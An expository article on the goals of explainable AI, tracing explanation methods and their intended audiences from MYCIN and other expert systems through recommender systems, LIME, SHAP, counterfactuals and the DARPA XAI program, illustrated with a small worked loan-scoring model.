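# Trustworthiness, informativeness and fairness as goals of explainable AI, and the shift toward specific stakeholders

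## What the three goals mean and who receives explanations

Explainable AI, or XAI, is the field that studies and develops methods for making an AI system's outputs or workings understandable to people. Its history runs from the expert systems of the 1970s, which reasoned from rules supplied by human specialists, to the large neural networks of 2026. Over that time, researchers, companies and legislators have expected explanations to give people grounds to trust AI systems, teach them something they could use, and lead to fairer decisions. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, list nine such goals, including trustworthiness, informativeness and fairness.

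These goals mean little until one knows who will receive the explanation. A page of numbers may explain a system to an engineer but not to a borrower. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define explainability relative to an audience, as does *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), a technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC.

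### A small loan model

A model, in machine learning, is a procedure that turns inputs into an output by means of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train a model is to set those numbers by computation so that its behavior fits a body of data, such as a bank's records of past loans. Suppose a bank has trained a model with only four parameters:

score = 40 + 0.5 × income − 0.8 × debt ratio + 2 × years at address

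Income is in thousands a year, and the debt ratio is the percentage of income that goes to debt payments. The bank approves any application that scores 50 or more. One applicant has an income of 40,000, a debt ratio of 30% and two years at the current address. This applicant scores 40 + 20 − 24 + 4 = 40, so the bank refuses the loan. The average applicant, with an income of 50,000, a debt ratio of 20% and five years at the address, scores 40 + 25 − 16 + 10 = 59.

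Anyone can rework this decision by hand, so the model is interpretable, meaning that it is simple enough for a person to follow directly. A model's size matters as much as its type. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call a person's ability to think through a model "simulatability", and they point out that a system of simple if-then rules loses this property once it has too many rules.

Deep neural networks, by contrast, have hundreds of layers and millions of parameters. Full access to the parameters does not help much, since a structure of that size is not usually intelligible to anyone, according to ISO/IEC's March 2025 draft of the same specification. A team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the past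 year the team has turned toward work likely to help with safety within about 18 months.

A model can also be opaque because a company keeps it secret. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses "black box" both for functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and for functions that are proprietary. If the bank does not publish the loan model's four parameters, the model is a black box to the applicant, however simple it is.

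A developer can respond to opacity either by building an interpretable model or by training whatever model performs best and then using a separate method to produce a post-hoc explanation. Rudin argues for interpretable models wherever the stakes are high. A separate explanation cannot match the original model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and the person reading it cannot tell whether theirs is one of those cases. This argument seems right about explanations that stand in for a whole model. It has less force against narrower statements about a single decision, some of which one can check exactly by running the model again.

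The usual defense of post-hoc explanation is that complex models are more accurate. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from this trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also accept it. Rudin calls the trade-off a myth, at least for data with meaningful columns like income and debt. In a project Rudin worked on to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. Reading the results and repairing the data produced larger gains. Loan applications contain this kind of data, so the burden of proof arguably falls on a bank that wants a more complicated model. Rudin's view is harder to defend for photographs and free text.

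### Explaining one refusal

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit or blame for an output. For a linear model such as this one, Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, multiplies each input's weight by the difference between the applicant's value and the average.

| Input | Applicant | Average | Weight | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 40 | 50 | 0.5 | −5 |
| Debt ratio (%) | 30 | 20 | −0.8 | −8 |
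| Years at address | 2 | 5 | 2 | −6 |

The three attributions add up to −19, the difference between the applicant's score of 40 and the average of 59. They depend on that comparison. Income adds 20 points to the applicant's score, and its attribution is negative only because the average applicant earns more. The attributions also don't show what approval would take, since the applicant is 19 points below the average but only 10 below the approval threshold.

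Dividing the credit is harder when inputs interact. Suppose the bank deducts a further 6 points from anyone who has both an income under 45,000 and a debt ratio over 25%. If we start from the average applicant and change the income first, the deduction applies only when the debt ratio changes too, so all 6 points are assigned to the debt ratio. If we change the debt ratio first, all 6 are assigned to income. SHAP averages over all possible orders, so it assigns 3 points to each. This average is known in game theory as the Shapley value. Lundberg and Lee prove that only this rule meets three conditions: the shares add up to the output, an absent input gets nothing, and an input whose contribution grows does not lose credit. The proof leaves open how to treat inputs that vary together. The simple formula behind the table assumes that inputs are independent, which income and debt ratio probably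 are not.

A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. For the applicant, a debt ratio of 17.5% would have been enough, because it cuts the debt term from 24 points to 14 and raises the score to 50. An income of 60,000 would also have been enough, as would seven years at the address, or an income of 48,000 together with a debt ratio of 22.5%. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, consider the smallest change ideal but grant that several varied counterfactuals may serve a person better, and that it matters which facts the person can change. Finding the smallest change also requires choosing how to compare a change in income with a change in years at an address. Much of the appeal of counterfactuals is that the bank can offer them without revealing its formula.

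Example-based explanations use other cases instead of numbers. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) surveys the types that draw on the training data. The bank could show the applicant a similar past case, such as someone with an income of 42,000, a debt ratio of 29% and two years at the address, who scored 41.8 and was also refused. It could show the nearest past case that ended in approval, which is a counterfactual based on a real person. A "semi-factual" would instead show that even an applicant with an income of 58,000, and otherwise the same figures, scored only 49. Prototypes are typical members of a class, such as a standard approved borrower, and influential instances are the training cases that most affected the model's parameters.

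The difficulty is deciding which cases count as "similar". One extra year at an address moves the score as much as 4,000 of extra income, so a search that compares the raw figures may return cases with close figures that differ greatly under the model's weighting. The recipient can also misunderstand why two cases were matched. Poché and colleagues give the example of two objects that are both red and round. A person may think they were matched by color when the model used shape.

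### Trustworthiness, informativeness and fairness

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes trust as a person's attitude that a system will help its users in a situation of uncertainty. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Trustworthiness is a property of the thing that people trust, as *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) stresses, and it concerns whether the system will perform as intended. If people who score above 50 mostly repay their loans and people well below 50 mostly would not, the loan model is trustworthy for that task. The loan officer may still trust or distrust it for other reasons, such as a tidy screen or one memorable mistake.

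The literature has not always distinguished trust from trustworthiness. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define trustworthiness as "the confidence of whether a model will act as intended", which leaves it unclear whether the confidence is a person's feeling or a fact about the model. The distinction matters because an explanation can raise trust in a bad model or, more usefully, lower it. *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats calibrating trust and assessing trustworthiness as separate aims. It also distinguishes between a system having a desirable property and a person being able to find out whether it does. Explanations mainly help people find out. A list of attributions does not itself make the loan model better at predicting repayment, although a developer who reads the list may notice a fault and fix it. ISO/IEC's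 specification similarly gives evaluating trustworthiness as the overarching goal of explainability.

Informativeness is how much true and usable information an explanation gives its recipient about the model or the decision. Researchers use the term faithfulness for how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. Suppose the bank tells customers that it refuses anyone with a debt ratio above 25%. This rule might match most of its decisions, including the one above, and still misdescribe the model, which also counts income and years at the address. An applicant with an income of 80,000, a debt ratio of 26% and five years at the address scores 69.2 and gets the loan. Rudin argues that even a rule that matched every decision could still be unfaithful, because two models can reach the same answers from different inputs.

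A faithful explanation can also be useless to the person who gets it. An applicant who needs the money now cannot do much with the fact that seven years at the address would have brought approval. The formula is as faithful as an explanation can be, but many applicants would still prefer the sentence about the debt ratio. Wachter and colleagues propose judging explanations by how well they help people in this position understand the decision, find grounds to contest it, and learn what to change to get a different result under the current model. The same explanation may do well on one aim and badly on another. The figure of 17.5% gives the applicant a target, but by itself it is poor evidence for a complaint that the bank weighs time at an address too heavily.

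Fairness is the least settled of the three goals. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, distinguish formal fairness, a mathematical condition on a system's decisions, from perceived fairness, which is how fair people judge a decision or system to be. Formal conditions fall into two main families. Group fairness requires parity between groups, such as equal approval rates for women and men, which the bank can check by counting approvals, without any explanation of the model. Individual fairness requires similar treatment for similar people. The loan model always gives identical applications identical scores, but this does little to show that it is fair, because the dispute is over which similarities should count. Two people with the same income and debts may have scores 10 points apart because one has lived five years longer at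 the same address. If frequent moves are more common in one ethnic group, time at the address is also a proxy, an input that carries information about a protected attribute without naming it.

Perceived fairness requires different evidence from formal fairness, such as surveys, and the two may not agree. Drawing on psychological research, Deck and colleagues divide perceived fairness into fairness of outcomes, procedures and information. An applicant might accept the refusal itself, object that the bank considered how long they had lived at their address, and resent a letter that gave no reasons. The bank could resolve the last complaint by giving reasons in the letter, without changing its approval rates.

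### The five stakeholder groups

A stakeholder is a person or body with an interest in an AI system. Langer and colleagues sort stakeholders into affected people, users, deployers, developers and regulators, and Deck and colleagues adopt the same five groups. In the loan case, the applicant is the affected person, the loan officer is the user, and the bank, which decided to put the model into use, is the deployer. Each would want to know something different about the same four parameters.

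- The applicant would ask why the bank refused, whether the debt ratio on file is correct, and what to change before applying again.
- The loan officer would ask when to follow the score and when to overrule it, for instance if the applicant has just started a better-paid job that the income figure does not reflect.
- The bank would ask whether its officers will accept the model and whether its use complies with lending law.
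- The developer would ask whether the weights reflect real patterns of repayment or some error in the training records.
- The regulator would ask whether the bank can show that the model does not unlawfully discriminate, and who is accountable for a wrong refusal.

Some publications divide stakeholders more finely. CFA Institute's *Explainable AI in Finance* (2025), from a professional body for investment analysts, identifies six groups in the finance industry. ISO/IEC's specification lists stakeholders under ten headings, including auditors and data suppliers. A person can belong to more than one group, as when a loan officer applies for a mortgage at the bank where they work.

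The groups' interests can also conflict. If the bank published its formula, the regulator could check it and the applicant could work out every route to approval. But competitors could copy it, and an applicant could reach 50 by claiming to have lived at the same address for seven years. Wachter and colleagues list protecting trade secrets and preventing this kind of gaming among the reasons organizations give for keeping their algorithms secret.

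## 1970s to 2014: explanations in expert systems and recommender systems

MYCIN, an expert system that a Stanford University team built in the 1970s to advise physicians on treating infections, introduced AI researchers to the idea that a program could explain its own advice. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by the MYCIN team, Edward Shortliffe first added a command that showed developers the if-then rule in use, written in the programming language LISP, to help them find errors. At its weekly meetings, the team realized that physicians could use the same display if it were in English, and by 1973 the program could translate its rules into English. That year, G. Anthony Gorry, who worked on a similar program at MIT, argued that a medical program must explain its steps in terms a physician can understand, so that experts can correct them.

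### How MYCIN answered "why" and "how"

MYCIN worked backward from a goal, such as identifying the organism behind an infection. It looked up the rules that could settle that goal, then treated the conditions of those rules as new goals. When it needed a fact that it had no rule for, it asked the physician. The program recorded this process in a tree, noting which rules it had tried for each goal, whether they had succeeded and, if not, why. A physician could type WHY to move up the tree and see the goal that a question served, or HOW to move down it and see the evidence for a conclusion.

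*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, first published in 1977) gives an example. The fifteenth question in one consultation was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. When the physician typed WHY, the program replied that the answer would help determine the organism's category, and it displayed the relevant rule. Three of the rule's conditions already held, including a laboratory stain result and the organism's rod shape. If it was also true that the patient had caught the infection outside hospital, there would be "strongly suggestive evidence", with a strength of 0.8, that the organism belonged to a family called Enterobacteriaceae. When the physician typed WHY again, the program displayed the next goal, which was to identify the organism. The physician then asked HOW the program had established the stain result. It replied "You said so"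 and gave the number of the relevant question.

The program could produce such answers because its rules used only about 60 building blocks, each with an English template. It could automatically translate any new rule made of the same blocks. The explanations were also faithful, unlike many post-hoc explanations, because the text came from the rules that had produced the advice. Even "You said so" was useful, because it let a physician trace a strange conclusion to a typing mistake.

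The MYCIN team's retrospective gives five reasons for wanting explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. These cover informativeness and trust, but not fairness. The team expected people who found the program's reasoning sensible on several test cases to be more likely to trust it on new ones. It also pointed out that physicians have to understand the grounds for advice because they are morally and legally responsible for what they do with it.

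### What physicians asked for

The team had assumed from early on that physicians would want explanations. Teach and Shortliffe later surveyed 146 physicians for *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (1981). Of these, 85 had registered for a Stanford course on medical computing, and the other 61 were among 149 Stanford faculty members and affiliated local physicians who were mailed the survey. The physicians rated 15 statements about what a computer consultation system should be able to do, from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important), as did 29 non-physicians on the course who worked in medical research or computing.

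| The system should... | Physicians | Non-physicians |
|---|---|---|
| explain its decisions to physicians | 1.42 | 1.78 |
| be portable and available at any time | 1.14 | 1.52 |
| improve the cost efficiency of tests and therapies | 0.85 | 1.11 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 | −0.22 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 | −0.26 |

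Explanation came first among 15 statements in a questionnaire for physicians. This doesn't show that physicians cared more about explanations than about accuracy, because the only statements about accuracy required that the system never make a mistake. Few physicians would ask that of a colleague, and no statement set the standard at the accuracy of a good specialist.

Teach and Shortliffe also conclude that physicians would reject a system that gave dogmatic advice, however accurate it was. They base this prediction on stated preferences, since nobody tried out a system as part of the survey. The sample also limits the conclusion. Teach and Shortliffe write in their recommendations that there is no reason to expect a national survey to differ much, but they grant in a footnote that they cannot generalize with certainty to physicians across the country, and the footnote seems safer to rely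 on.

The survey recommended that systems adapt their explanations to the user's background knowledge. Jerry Wallis had begun work on a prototype that did this at Stanford in 1980. It assigned a measure of complexity to each rule and concept, and used these measures to choose how much of a causal chain to show, based on the user's expertise. *The Need for User Models in Generating Expert System Explanations* criticizes most systems for neglecting such tailoring, even though their users differed in knowledge, goals and preferences.

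### What the rules left out

William Clancey built a program called GUIDON to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules, and found that MYCIN's explanations helped them surprisingly little. An experienced physician may only need a reminder of a rule, but a student needs to know why to believe it.

One of MYCIN's rules was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (1983), points out that the program doesn't contain the reason, which is that the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN could reach the right prescription without this fact, but a physician has to know it to weigh stained teeth against a dangerous infection. Another rule linked steroid treatment to certain bacteria as causes of meningitis. It left out that steroids weaken the immune response, which can let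 bacteria that normally live in the body cause disease.

The order of MYCIN's questions was just as hard to explain. MYCIN asked about alcoholism before steroids because it tried rules in numerical order, and the alcoholism rule was number 535 while the steroids rule was number 543. A student who asked about this order, hoping to learn how physicians think, could not learn that from the real reason. In other cases the order did reflect a medical strategy, because a rule's author had arranged its conditions to follow one, but nothing in the program recorded that strategy.

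The numbers in the rules could also mislead readers. The steroids rule gave the bacterium *E. coli* a strength of 0.4, which a reader would probably take for a probability. According to Clancey, the numbers in such causal rules generally combined probability with a judgment of costs and benefits, such as how important it was to consider a disease when choosing treatment. So a physician could misunderstand the rule even when reading an exact copy of it.

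Clancey adds that physicians often could not justify rules they believed and followed, or justified them slowly and tentatively. Passing on the expert's reasons would therefore not always be enough for a program to explain its rules. For some rules, the developers would have had to find the reasons in medical science.

William Swartout reached a similar conclusion at MIT while working on the Digitalis Therapy Advisor. Digitalis strengthens and steadies the heartbeat but is poisonous in excess, and the program helped physicians adjust the dose. In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows run it and ask questions aloud. Some asked how it calculated a figure, which its explanation routines could show. Some were unsure what a term meant. Others asked why a step made medical sense, such as why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout had to explain that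 himself, because the reason was that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug.

The old program produced explanations by translating its code into English. Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, gives an example of a poor result. An explanation of how the program had checked a patient's thyroid function listed items added to or removed from its internal records, and only hinted at the important point, that the patient would get a lower dose. This might have been useful to a programmer, but Swartout thought it more likely to confuse a physician than to enlighten one. The programmer had known the medical reasons but hadn't put them in the code. The program could work without them, just as a person can bake a cake without knowing what the baking powder is for.

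Swartout's remedy was XPLAIN, a system that generated the advisory program and recorded how it did so. It started from a model of causes and effects in the body and a set of general principles. One principle was to give less of a drug to a patient whose condition makes the drug's dangerous effects more likely. XPLAIN searched its causal model for such conditions, found low potassium and high calcium, and added a check for each to the program.

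When a physician asked why the program needed the potassium level, XPLAIN could use this record to explain that low potassium can lead to a dangerous heart rhythm called ventricular fibrillation, that too much digitalis can do so in the same way, and that the program therefore reduces the digitalis dose if potassium is low. If the physician then asked about calcium, XPLAIN gave a shorter answer that pointed out the parallel with potassium. XPLAIN also marked which steps were only record-keeping, so that it could omit them from explanations for medical staff.

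This was an improvement, but it took a lot of work, because developers who wanted to move to a new area of medicine had to supply a new causal model and new principles. Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018), in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, note that stronger forms of explanation arrived only when the expert-systems boom was effectively over, and so had little influence at the time. This history underlies a later argument that neglecting users could bring another "AI winter", a period of lost interest and funding.

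Until the 1990s, no one had tested whether reasons were more convincing than traces. Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, had 20 practicing auditors evaluate the output of a simulated expert system for auditing. The system offered a trace of its steps, a justification of the reasoning behind them, or an account of its overall strategy. For MYCIN's tetracycline advice, a trace would have cited the rule against giving the drug to children under eight, and a justification would have explained that it can stain their developing teeth.

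Explanations made the auditors more willing to accept the system's conclusions, and justifications changed their attitudes the most. This supports Clancey's and Swartout's view of what people found missing from a trace, though the evidence comes from only 20 auditors in one laboratory. The result does not show whether the auditors became better at telling good advice from bad. Ye and Johnson expected their results to carry over to other fields where decisions have serious consequences and are hard to verify, but a convincing justification for a wrong answer could also do the most harm in those fields.

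### Recommender systems and the aims of explanation

Recommender systems, which suggest films, books or products, brought explanations to ordinary consumers. Many use collaborative filtering, which predicts how much a person will like a film from the ratings of people with similar tastes. An explanation may simply describe the film well enough for the person to decide whether to watch it, rather than justify a rule as in a medical expert system. Recommendations also have an advantage for research, because a person can watch the film and find out whether the explanation gave the right impression.

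Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl (2000), in *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations*, compared 21 ways of explaining a suggestion from MovieLens, a film recommendation site. They asked 78 users to imagine choosing a film to see at the cinema and to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to go. A simple bar chart that grouped similar users' ratings into good, neutral and bad scored highest. A statement of how often MovieLens had correctly predicted the user's ratings in the past scored nearly as well, though it is evidence of the system's trustworthiness and gives no information about the film. More detailed statistical displays often did poorly, and some scored lower than giving no further information. These scores measure willingness to see a film, and in a separate field test Herlocker and colleagues could not establish that explanations helped people choose better films.

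Nava Tintarev and Judith Masthoff made such differences explicit in *A Survey of Explanations in Recommender Systems* (2007). They distinguished seven aims:

- transparency: showing how the system works
- scrutability: letting users tell the system that it is wrong
- trust: increasing users' confidence in the system
- effectiveness: helping users make good decisions
- persuasiveness: convincing users to try or buy something
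- efficiency: helping users decide faster
- satisfaction: making the system more pleasant or easier to use

A shop and its customers may well rank these goals differently. The shop gains from persuasiveness, at least until customers stop believing its suggestions, while customers mostly want effectiveness.

Bilgic and Mooney (2005), in *Explaining Recommendations*, had already shown that these two aims can conflict. They asked people to rate a recommended book twice, first from the explanation alone and then after reading about the book. The two ratings should be close if the explanation is effective, and the first will be higher if it oversells the book. A chart of similar readers' ratings, the kind that had done best with MovieLens users, led people to overestimate the books. People judged more accurately when the explanation listed keywords from the book's description or showed which of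 their earlier ratings had led to the suggestion. The participants did not read the books in full, so their second ratings only approximate how much they would have enjoyed them. Even so, the experiment shows why a designer who picks the explanation with the highest acceptance may pick one that misinforms people.

### What was known by 2014

By the late 1990s, business researchers had spent years studying the purpose of explanations without reaching a settled answer. *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-Based System Explanations* (1996) observes that people had assumed since MYCIN that knowledge-based systems must explain themselves, although no theory justified the use of explanations. Gregor and Benbasat (1999), in *Explanations from intelligent systems*, still found that the benefits were poorly understood. There was some evidence that explanations could make advice more acceptable, but much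 less on whether they helped people catch a system's mistakes. Researchers had hardly considered fairness to the people affected by a decision.

Machine learning then removed much of what the earlier methods had relied on. As Preece and colleagues point out, a deep neural network has no symbolic rules from which to produce a readable trace. Swartout's XPLAIN preserved the reasons a programmer would have had for each step, but training sets a network's parameters, so no programmer has a reason for each one that XPLAIN could have recorded.

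## 2015 to 2019: general goals for explaining machine learning

After a deep neural network's breakthrough in image recognition in 2012, machine learning models spread into medicine, lending and criminal justice. Developers judged them mainly by their accuracy on test data held back from training. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that shows why this accuracy may not be enough. It predicted pneumonia patients' risk of dying and rated those with asthma as lower risk. This was accurate because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. But if a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would have lost the treatment that kept their risk low.

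Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, uses this case to show that a model can do well on test data and still fail in use. More test data from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, but a physician who saw how the model treated asthma might have noticed it. Several research groups were making similar arguments by then. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues found through a database search that interest in explaining models became widespread in 2017.

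### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME). LIME can explain any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, because it needs only the model's outputs. It relies on the idea that a complicated model may behave almost like a simple weighted sum for inputs close to one particular case.

LIME explains how a model classified a text by making thousands of copies with random words deleted, running the model on each copy, and fitting a weighted sum to the results. Suppose a classifier gives a message a 90% probability of coming from an atheism discussion group. This falls to 40% without the word "Posting", 88% without "belief", and 38% without either. A sum that starts at 38 and adds 50 for "Posting" and 2 for "belief" matches all four results, so the explanation would show that the classifier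 relies mostly on "Posting".

With more words, a perfect match is rarely possible. LIME then looks for the sum *g* that makes this total as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here *z* is an altered copy, *f(z)* is the model's output for it, and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as the copy becomes less like the original. A limit on the number of words in the explanation, usually ten in Ribeiro and colleagues' tests, keeps it readable. For photographs, LIME grays out patches of the image instead of deleting words.

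To check faithfulness, Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple models that used at most ten words to classify any product review. On average, LIME found more than 90% of the words these models used. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that no weighted sum will be faithful if a model behaves very irregularly even near the case being explained. They considered LIME fairly robust to the randomness of its sampling, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found that the sampling adds uncertainty that users should not overlook. Two runs on the same text may highlight different words.

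Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably in use. They tested the second kind of trust with two classifiers that sorted messages by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. The first was 94.0% accurate on test data, but it relied on clues peculiar to that dataset. For example, the word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The second classifier, trained after the researchers had removed many of these clues, scored 88.6%. But on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects, the first classifier was right 57.3% of the time and the second 69.0%.

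The worse classifier had the higher test accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited people online who knew something about religion but were not machine learning experts, and showed them both classifiers' explanations for up to six messages. Most people picked the better classifier, and more did so with LIME than with a simpler explanation method. No group saw the messages without explanations, so the experiment didn't measure how much the explanations helped. But in an earlier study that Ribeiro and colleagues cite, people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on this dataset without noticing its problems.

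In a second experiment, participants read LIME's explanations of the worse classifier and marked words it should ignore. Three rounds of this took less than 11 minutes in total and made the classifier considerably more accurate on the web pages.

For a third experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. All the wolves in its training photos stood in snow and none of the huskies did, so the classifier learned to detect snow. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, first without explanations and then with them.

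| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible clue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Here explanations lowered the students' trust in an unreliable classifier. The students did not also judge a good classifier, so explanations might have lowered their trust in that too. In all three experiments, the participants did a developer's work of choosing, repairing or diagnosing a model, so the results provide little evidence about what explanations do for a loan applicant.

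### Lipton's objection

Lipton argued that researchers were using the word "interpretability" without an agreed meaning, and that it covered several different aims, including trust, informativeness, fair and ethical decisions, causality (finding possible causes to investigate) and transferability (whether a model will work in new conditions). In each case, people ask for an interpretation because the score that developers optimize leaves out something important. An employer, for example, may want hiring decisions to be productive, ethical and legal, but can't easily express ethics as a number.

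The case for interpretability depends on what trust means. If trust means confidence that a model will perform well, Lipton argues, a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretability serves no purpose. If it means feeling at ease, people might feel that way because they understand the model, even if that understanding has no practical use. Trust could also mean being willing to hand over control, which depends on where the model makes its mistakes. People lose nothing by handing over control if the model fails only on cases that they also get wrong, but they should keep supervising it if it fails on cases they find easy. The first argument holds only if the accuracy test resembles real use, as Lipton recognizes. The message classifier was 94% accurate on a test that did not resemble real use.

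To illustrate informativeness, Lipton compares a model to an academic advisor whose student asks where to submit a paper. The student could do more with the advisor's reasons than with just the name of a conference. A model can be informative without showing how it works, for instance by pointing a physician to similar cases.

Lipton also disputes the assumption that linear models are always easier to interpret than neural networks. A linear model can be too large to understand, and its weights can be misleading. In a model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

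Lipton's more serious warning is that developers who adjust post-hoc explanations until people like them may produce explanations that are plausible but false. Lipton notes that people also give such explanations, as when a university disguises racial or gender discrimination by attributing its admissions decisions to "leadership" or "originality". Such an explanation could raise trust and perceived fairness while hiding the facts a rejected applicant would need to contest the decision. Lipton therefore asks researchers to specify which aim they mean and to show that their explanations achieve it.

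### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed a way to test such claims. They complained that researchers mostly judged interpretability on the principle of "you'll know it when you see it", and they saw some urgency because European data protection rules were due to apply in 2018. They distinguish three levels of evaluation, which the loan model can illustrate:

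- **Application-grounded** evaluation tests real users on a real task, such as whether loan officers catch more wrong refusals when they have explanations.
- **Human-grounded** evaluation tests people on a simplified task. Volunteers might see an explanation and a new application, and predict the model's score.
- **Functionally-grounded** evaluation involves no people. A researcher measures some property that stands in for quality, such as how few inputs an explanation mentions.

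The first level gives the strongest evidence but requires the most resources. The third requires few, but it depends on an assumption, for example that shorter explanations are easier to understand. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend using it mainly for types of model that have already passed tests with people. LIME's 90% result belongs to the third level, and the husky experiment is closest to the second. Neither shows that LIME helps physicians make better diagnoses.

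Doshi-Velez and Kim also argue that the need for explanation arises from "incompleteness", when developers cannot fully state what they want from a system. For example, nobody can list every way in which a lending model might discriminate. Ordinary uncertainty is different because engineers can calculate it, as they do with the margin of error in an estimate of a missile's position. A machine that sorts mail by postal code needs no explanation, because people have tested such systems thoroughly and a mistake does little harm.

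Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore claimed only that explanations can help people check whether a system is fair when they have no complete definition of fairness to program into it. They also expected the kind of explanation people need to vary with their expertise, the time they have, and whether they want to understand one decision or the whole model. A clinician at a bedside has to understand an explanation quickly, while someone investigating discrimination may be willing to spend hours on it. They presented these differences as hypotheses to test in experiments.

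### The DARPA program

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, began a four-year program on explainable AI in May 2017. According to *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019), the program aimed to enable users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Because trust had to be appropriate, an explanation that persuaded an intelligence analyst to accept a false alarm would fail this aim even though it increased trust.

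The explanations were meant for end users, such as that analyst or the operator of an autonomous vehicle. Users were supposed to learn a system's strengths and weaknesses and anticipate its behavior in new situations. Eleven teams developed methods, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. Gunning and Aha describe a plan to compare four groups of users. Three would receive full, partial or no explanations, and the fourth would use a standard system that could not produce them. The teams were to measure users' satisfaction, understanding, task performance and appropriate trust.

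The program assumed that the most accurate models tend to be the least explainable, a trade-off that Rudin calls a myth. Gunning and Aha illustrate the trade-off with a graph they describe as notional, so the graph is not evidence for it.

By the time the program ended in 2021, about 12,700 people had taken part in its user studies, most of them online and without supervision. That year the program manager, Turek, summarized the lessons in *Explainable AI (XAI)*. People preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help, and were more useful when the AI was wrong. The effort of interpreting explanations could also make people perform worse. So users liking an explanation is weak evidence that it helps them. These brief conclusions come from very different studies, and DARPA dropped its plan to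 test the teams on common problems, so they do not show which methods work best.

In one study, radiologists saw example images that explained how an algorithm detected a collapsed lung. They were better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at identifying the condition. The explanations may therefore have been informative about the algorithm, but the study doesn't show that they improved the radiologists' diagnoses. Another team used an explanation method to check whether an image classifier relied on the right parts of a picture, and raised its accuracy on bird species from 82.3% to 85.0%. Developers can evidently use explanations to improve a model, which makes the supposed trade-off between accuracy and explainability seem less strict.

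Turek also divides the audience into developers, end users, and policymakers or regulators, who use explanations for different purposes. This division has no separate category for people affected by a system's decisions.

### Nine goals and their audiences

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues reviewed about 400 publications in 2019. They thought DARPA's aim was incomplete because it covered understanding and trust but left out goals such as causality and fairness. They defined an explainable AI as one that, given an audience, "produces details or reasons to make its functioning clear or easy to understand". The nine goals describe what the audience might use that understanding for, which the definition leaves open.

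The table below gives each goal, the main audiences Barredo Arrieta and colleagues assign to it, and the number of different papers they list for it.

| Goal | What explanations should do | Main audiences | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | give confidence that the model will act as intended | domain experts, affected users | 9 |
| Causality | suggest possible causes to test | domain experts, managers, regulators | 7 |
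| Transferability | show where else the model could work | domain experts, data scientists | 50 |
| Informativeness | give information that supports a decision | all | 111 |
| Confidence | show how stable and reliable the model is | domain experts, developers, managers, regulators | 15 |
| Fairness | show what affects a result, so that people can check it for bias | affected users, regulators | 14 |
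| Accessibility | let non-experts take part in development | product owners, managers, affected users | 31 |
| Interactivity | let users adjust the model | domain experts, affected users | 8 |
| Privacy awareness | show what private information the model holds | affected users, regulators | 1 |

The table covers 134 papers, many under several goals. It lists 83% of them under informativeness, 10% under fairness and 7% under trustworthiness. Yet Barredo Arrieta and colleagues report that several authors consider trustworthiness the primary aim of explainable AI. They notice this mismatch and respond that trust may be far from the only purpose.

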